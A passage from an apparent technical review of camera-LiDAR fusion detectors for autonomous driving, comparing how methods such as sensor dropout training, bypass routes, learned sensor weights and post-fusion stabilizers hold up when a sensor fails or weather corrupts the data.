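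⅓ × 68.5 + ⅔ × 35.6 ≈ 47

The ordinary BEVFusion misses objects in the blind sector mainly because its training never required it to find them by camera alone.

TransFusion gains nothing from this training. Without LiDAR points in the blind sector, it has no object query there for training to improve. Its "seen" scores, like BEVFusion's, come from an earlier paper, but the difference between the two models is consistent with their designs. The same limit may explain why MVX-Net, which attaches image features to LiDAR data, gained nothing under LiDAR faults. The clean-data scores that Ding and colleagues list beside these results come from the ordinary models, so it remains unclear how this training affects accuracy on clean data.

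### Training with one sensor hidden

A detector can also train with one sensor switched off, without any simulated weather or noise. *SB-BEVFusion* trains BEVFusion this way, using every sample three times, once with both sensors, once with LiDAR alone and once with cameras alone. The detector averages the camera and LiDAR feature maps when it has both, and passes a single map on unchanged when the other is missing. The same later layers process all three cases. The table shows clean mAP.

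| Input | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

Without camera input, SB-BEVFusion loses only about 3 points, compared with 10 for BEVFusion, so most of BEVFusion's loss came from later layers that had never processed LiDAR features alone. The repair slightly lowers NDS on clean data, from 70.3 to 69.7.

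The camera-only score improves but stays far below the 33 to 36 mAP that camera-only versions of BEVFusion reach. The experimenters froze both encoders and retrained only the later layers. Joint training had already left the camera branch weak, as Liu and colleagues showed, and retraining the later layers cannot add features the branch never learned.

Hiding a sensor hardly helps against corruption. Average NDS over five corruptions at three severity levels rises from 0.527 to 0.532. The paper reports retained NDS as 0.749 before and 0.768 after, though its individual scores work out to 0.763. The gain is probably small because the detector skips the averaging step only when a sensor is absent, so a foggy image still gets half the weight.

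Retained accuracy is also misleading here. A variant that keeps the larger of the two values in each square, instead of averaging them, scores higher on corrupted data (0.538). It ranks lower in retained accuracy only because its clean score is also higher.

*MambaFusion* trains the whole network, including the encoders, while randomly hiding a sensor with probability 0.15. It keeps 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without LiDAR. Cao and colleagues' object counts imply ideal shares of about 87% and 67%. The match is partly luck, since the ideal shares are based on object counts and MambaFusion's are based on mAP. MambaFusion also uses eight successive frames, and the paper does not test a version without sensor hiding. Still, the result shows that a fusion detector does not have to fail completely when it loses LiDAR.

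### Letting LiDAR detections bypass a failed camera

CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet both score zero without images, although the point cloud is intact. Gao and colleagues gave each a second route for LiDAR information:

- In CLOCs, a shortcut carries confident LiDAR boxes that have no counterpart in the fused output past the fusion step.
- In Frustum ConvNet, a second 2D detector works on a front view drawn from the point cloud. Its rectangles select LiDAR points in addition to those that the image rectangles select.

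Neither change involves training on corrupted images. The table shows how much each one increases retained accuracy when some pixels are missing.

| Pixels removed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Frustum ConvNet | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Of the repairs, this one shows the cause of the loss most clearly. The modified detectors keep 94% and 99% of their clean accuracy without any image, so almost all of the loss came from the rule that combined the sensors. For Frustum ConvNet, rectangles from the point cloud evidently select cars about as well as those from the image.

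The shortcut in CLOCs could let in false alarms that the image detector would normally rank lower. The loss of 0.01 with a tenth of the pixels missing suggests that this does little harm, at least for cars on KITTI.

When Gao and colleagues removed LiDAR points instead, the modified CLOCs did no better than the original. CLOCs has no camera-based 3D detector, so it had no other boxes to replace the missing ones.

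### Learned weights for each sensor

A bypass helps when one sensor fails outright. For partial damage, Huang and colleagues let the network set the balance between LiDAR features L and camera features C:

fused = w · L + (1 − w) · C, with w = sigmoid(MLP(L + C))

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network, and a sigmoid function turns its output into a weight between 0 and 1. Another version uses an attention layer. Both versions were trained only on clean KITTI data and tested with simulated weather on both sensors.

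In all four fusion designs, the weights shifted sensibly, towards the camera in snow and towards the LiDAR in strong sunlight. The BEV design gained the most. Its average AP in bad weather rose from 60.7 to 66.1 with learned weights and to 67.1 with attention. Its clean AP also rose, from 78.9 to about 82.6.

Those gains probably overstate the effect of the weights. Huang and colleagues also built an unmodified BEV design on a different backbone, which scored 64.8 in bad weather and 82.5 on clean data. The weighted versions closely resemble it, and if they share its backbone, the weights add only one or two points. In the ray design, the attention layer raised the bad-weather average from 62.3 to 65.7 but lowered clean AP from 85.3 to 81.0.

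In heavy rain and snow, the weighted BEV versions score between 53 and 56, while the unmodified design scores about 55 when the weather affects only the point cloud. So shifting weight to the camera does not recover the cars the LiDAR missed, perhaps because the camera features in this design add little.

### Splitting the features and recombining them

To stop bad features from one sensor spoiling good ones from the other, Ding and colleagues split the features of BEVFusion's two maps before combining them again:

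1. **Encode.** The encoders of BEVFusion produce a camera map and a LiDAR map.
2. **Extract what the sensors share.** One small network processes both maps, and a training loss penalises the squared difference between its two outputs. The result should describe things that either sensor can supply, such as an object's class, position and size.
3. **Extract the rest.** A separate network for each sensor computes features that only this sensor supplies. A second loss penalises overlap with the shared features. These networks use attention to sample a few places in the map, so they can learn to avoid damaged areas.
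4. **Exchange.** The camera features take in the shared features from the LiDAR and then the LiDAR map itself. The LiDAR features do the same with the camera's.
5. **Combine.** Three small networks, called experts, process the camera features, the LiDAR features and both together. A router predicts three weights for them, which add up to 1, and the detection head receives the weighted sum.

The third expert covers the case of two damaged sensors. The routing is soft, meaning that all three experts normally contribute.

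Features that are all zero would minimize the losses in steps 2 and 3, because they agree perfectly and never overlap. To prevent this, training includes an extra detection head that must find objects from the shared features. Without that head, the two losses lower mean retained mAP from 77.4% to 74.2%.

| Version | Clean mAP | Mean retained mAP |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 77.4% |
| With splitting only | 68.6 | 78.2% |
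| With recombination only | 69.1 | 78.9% |
| With both | 69.5 | 81.7% |

Together, the two parts gain 4.3 percentage points, almost twice the sum of their separate gains. Accuracy on clean data also rises, and the detector slows from 4.0 to 3.9 frames per second. It needs about a fifth more computation than BEVFusion, but extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because MetaBEV needs even more and retains only 77.9%.

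The detector achieved this gain after training only on clean data, so it had seen none of the corruptions in the average. The gain is larger for reductions in sensor coverage, where mean retained mAP rises from 55.9% to 64.1%, than for the six camera corruptions, where it rises from 93.6% to 94.5%. With a single LiDAR beam left, the score about doubles, from 11.3 to 22.8 mAP. BEVFusion evidently failed to use helpful image information when the point cloud was poor.

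With the field of view limited to 120 degrees, the new design scores 7.6 points higher than BEVFusion when neither has trained on the fault. Training BEVFusion on the fault raises its score by 19.5 points, and once both have trained on it, the new design leads by only 3.7. For this fault, training therefore matters more than how the network combines its features. But vehicles will also meet faults that nobody simulated, and for those only the smaller gain from the new design is available.

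### Correcting the map after fusion

The Post Fusion Stabilizer, by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, leaves an existing detector unchanged and adds a correction module between the fused map and the detection head. The module's first block rescales each feature across the whole map to undo general shifts, such as those caused by darkness. The second estimates how reliable each square of the map is, which it learns from the share of LiDAR points that survive a corruption there. The third adds corrections, mainly in unreliable squares. At the start of training, the module passes the map through almost unchanged, which protects accuracy on clean data.

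Dong, Thakkar and colleagues trained the module on the same eight corruptions they used in their main test, so those results don't measure how well it handles unseen corruptions. The table shows BEVFusion's mAP at the highest severity.

| Input | Without stabilizer | With stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Water on lenses | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Low light | 58.8 | 63.2 |
| All cameras off | 62.6 | 63.8 |
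| One LiDAR beam in eight left | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| Rotated and shifted LiDAR | 46.8 | 47.5 |

Without the stabilizer, dark images reduced accuracy more than missing images did. With it, the model scores between 63 and 64 whether the lenses are wet, the scene is dark or the cameras are dead. The stabilizer seems to stop bad images from doing damage, but it doesn't recover much useful information from them. The rescaling block alone accounts for 2.6 of the 4.4 points gained in low light, so a general shift in the features caused much of the loss, and a simple correction can undo that shift.

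The module barely helps BEVFusion when the LiDAR is displaced, even though it was trained on this fault. When the points themselves move, the fused map contains well-formed objects in the wrong places. *MambaFusion* had more success with a displaced camera, which is a milder problem. Its module learns to realign the camera and LiDAR maps. With a camera error of 1 degree and 10 centimetres, this cut the loss from 5.3 to 3.2 NDS points in the paper's test.

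The stabilizer also improved BEVFusion's accuracy on the 200 real frames from Dong, Thakkar and colleagues' own car, without training on those recordings. It raised mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 in the evening, which reduced the evening loss relative to daytime from 27% to 17%. Training on simulated darkness therefore helped somewhat in real darkness, although 200 frames are too few for a firm estimate.

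### Choosing a sensor for each object

While the stabilizer corrects one fused map, *SARFusion* keeps three complete routes to a detection, through the camera, the LiDAR or both, and picks one for each object query. Its router uses features near the query's position in the image and on the ground, which show the local quality of the data, and a summary of the whole scene, which reflects weather and time of day. The network learned to recognise these conditions by matching scenes with short text descriptions. Because the router makes a hard choice, unlike Ding and colleagues' soft weights, a bad camera feature cannot corrupt a detection that takes the LiDAR route.

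The design needs the router to choose among its three routes. With three routes and no router, mAP on clean data falls from 70.7 to 52.4, and adding the router restores it to 70.8. The scene summary adds another 0.3. These comparisons all use clean data, so they don't measure how much the router contributes in bad weather.

It is also uncertain whether SARFusion's training data included the weather it was tested on. The paper describes evaluation without training for particular conditions, but the router learned from examples with "modality degradation or dropout", and the paper does not specify what kinds.

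*MambaFusion* instead weights the sensors separately in each square of the map. Every sensor predicts its own uncertainty, as a variance σ², and the fusion step divides by it:

fused = (g · C/σ_C² + (1 − g) · L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

The factor g reflects things like point density and distance. If g is 0.5 and the camera's variance is four times the LiDAR's, the camera gets one fifth of the weight.

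Under Gaussian pixel noise, MambaFusion scores 74.6 mAP, against 74.9 on clean data. Good weighting should protect the detector from a single bad sensor, but it cannot fully explain this result, because a detector that ignored the noisy images completely would fall to about 64, its score without cameras. The camera branch must therefore still have supplied good features, even though the same noise cuts the camera-only BEVFormer to 36% of its clean mAP. The paper does not explain this resilience.

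### The large gains in fog

The stabilizer's most impressive result is in fog on nuScenes-C, where it raises BEVFusion's mAP from 54.1 to 67.9. The table lists this result with others on that benchmark. RoboFusion, an earlier detector, adds a large pretrained image-segmentation model.

| Detector | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
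| BEVFusion with stabilizer | 69.5 | 65.5 | not given | 67.9 | 65.6 |
| UniBEV with stabilizer | 65.3 | 63.6 | not given | 65.7 | 61.3 |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| RoboFusion | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |

The stabilizer was not trained on fog, but two of its eight training corruptions imitate parts of it, so the fog test is not a clean test of an unseen corruption. One of the two puts water on the lenses and a haze over the whole image, and the other removes distant LiDAR points to simulate attenuation in the air.

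Even this exposure does not explain a gain of 13.8 points. The stabilizer improves BEVFusion by 3.6 points when lenses are wet, by 0.8 points when distant LiDAR points are missing, and by no more than 5.4 points on any corruption it was trained on. It would be odd if it helped most with a corruption that its training included only indirectly.

UniBEV's scores add to the doubt. With the stabilizer, it scores 65.7 in fog and 65.3 in clear weather. Fog should not improve detection, especially when the same fog lowers BEVFusion's score by 14 points.

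A difference in the test data could explain both oddities. The scores for the unmodified BEVFusion match those that Dong, Kang and colleagues first published with nuScenes-C, so Dong, Thakkar and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the detector again. If their own fog was milder, its effect would look like an improvement from the stabilizer. The other new detectors work in very different ways, yet they also score between 66 and 69 in comparisons with the same old baseline. This pattern is consistent with a shared difference in the data but does not prove one.

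The 7.8-point lead that SARFusion reports in fog also depends on leaving RoboFusion out of the comparison. The strongest competitor the paper includes is CMT, with 61.4. RoboFusion's 67.0 would cut the lead to 2.2 points.

Ding and colleagues provide a more reliable estimate because they tested all detectors on the same corrupted data. When heavy fog affects both sensors, their design scores 63.9 mAP and BEVFusion scores 58.9. One of those 5 points comes from their design's higher accuracy on clean data.

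### What routing can do when both sensors are bad

A router can only choose among the features that the branches deliver. In the earlier example, where a corruption independently hides 40% of objects from each sensor, a router that chooses perfectly for each object still misses 16%, and one that picks a single sensor for the whole scene misses 40%. If both sensors miss the same objects, both routers miss 40%.

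Real fog hides distant objects from both sensors. In nuScenes-C, the fog added to images does not depend on distance, so the camera may still show a distant car that has vanished from the point cloud. This gives a router more to choose from than it would have in real fog, which may be another reason for the high fog scores.

In snow, SARFusion retains 91% of its clean mAP and MambaFusion 87%, both less than the 92% retained by the unmodified BEVFusion. The two newer detectors score higher than BEVFusion in snow only because their clean mAP is higher. RoboFusion retains 96%, and MambaFusion scores 1.9 points below it in snow despite leading by 5 points on clean data. *MambaFusion* attributes this to snow damaging the data from both sensors at once.

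Ding and colleagues' detector uses three expert modules. When heavy snow or motion blur affects both sensors, its mAP falls by only one point less than BEVFusion's.

Training may be part of the problem when both sensors are corrupted. SARFusion's router is trained to choose the LiDAR when the images are bad, the camera when the point cloud is bad, and fusion when both are informative, but the paper defines no correct choice for when both are bad. Ding and colleagues' router has an expert for that case but is trained only on clean data. Simultaneous faults make up 9% of the stabilizer's training samples, but its main test corrupts one sensor at a time.

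A better router would still depend on what the branches can extract. The *RayD3D* result in snow suggests that training on corrupted data could improve what they extract. None of these studies has combined such training in both branches with routing and then tested the detector on a different kind of snow.

Even with these repairs, detectors still miss some objects. Ding and colleagues show scenes in which heavy fog erases a region from both the image and the point cloud, and their detector misses everything there. To find those objects, a car would need earlier frames in which they were visible, or another sensor, such as the radar or gated camera used in SAMFusion.
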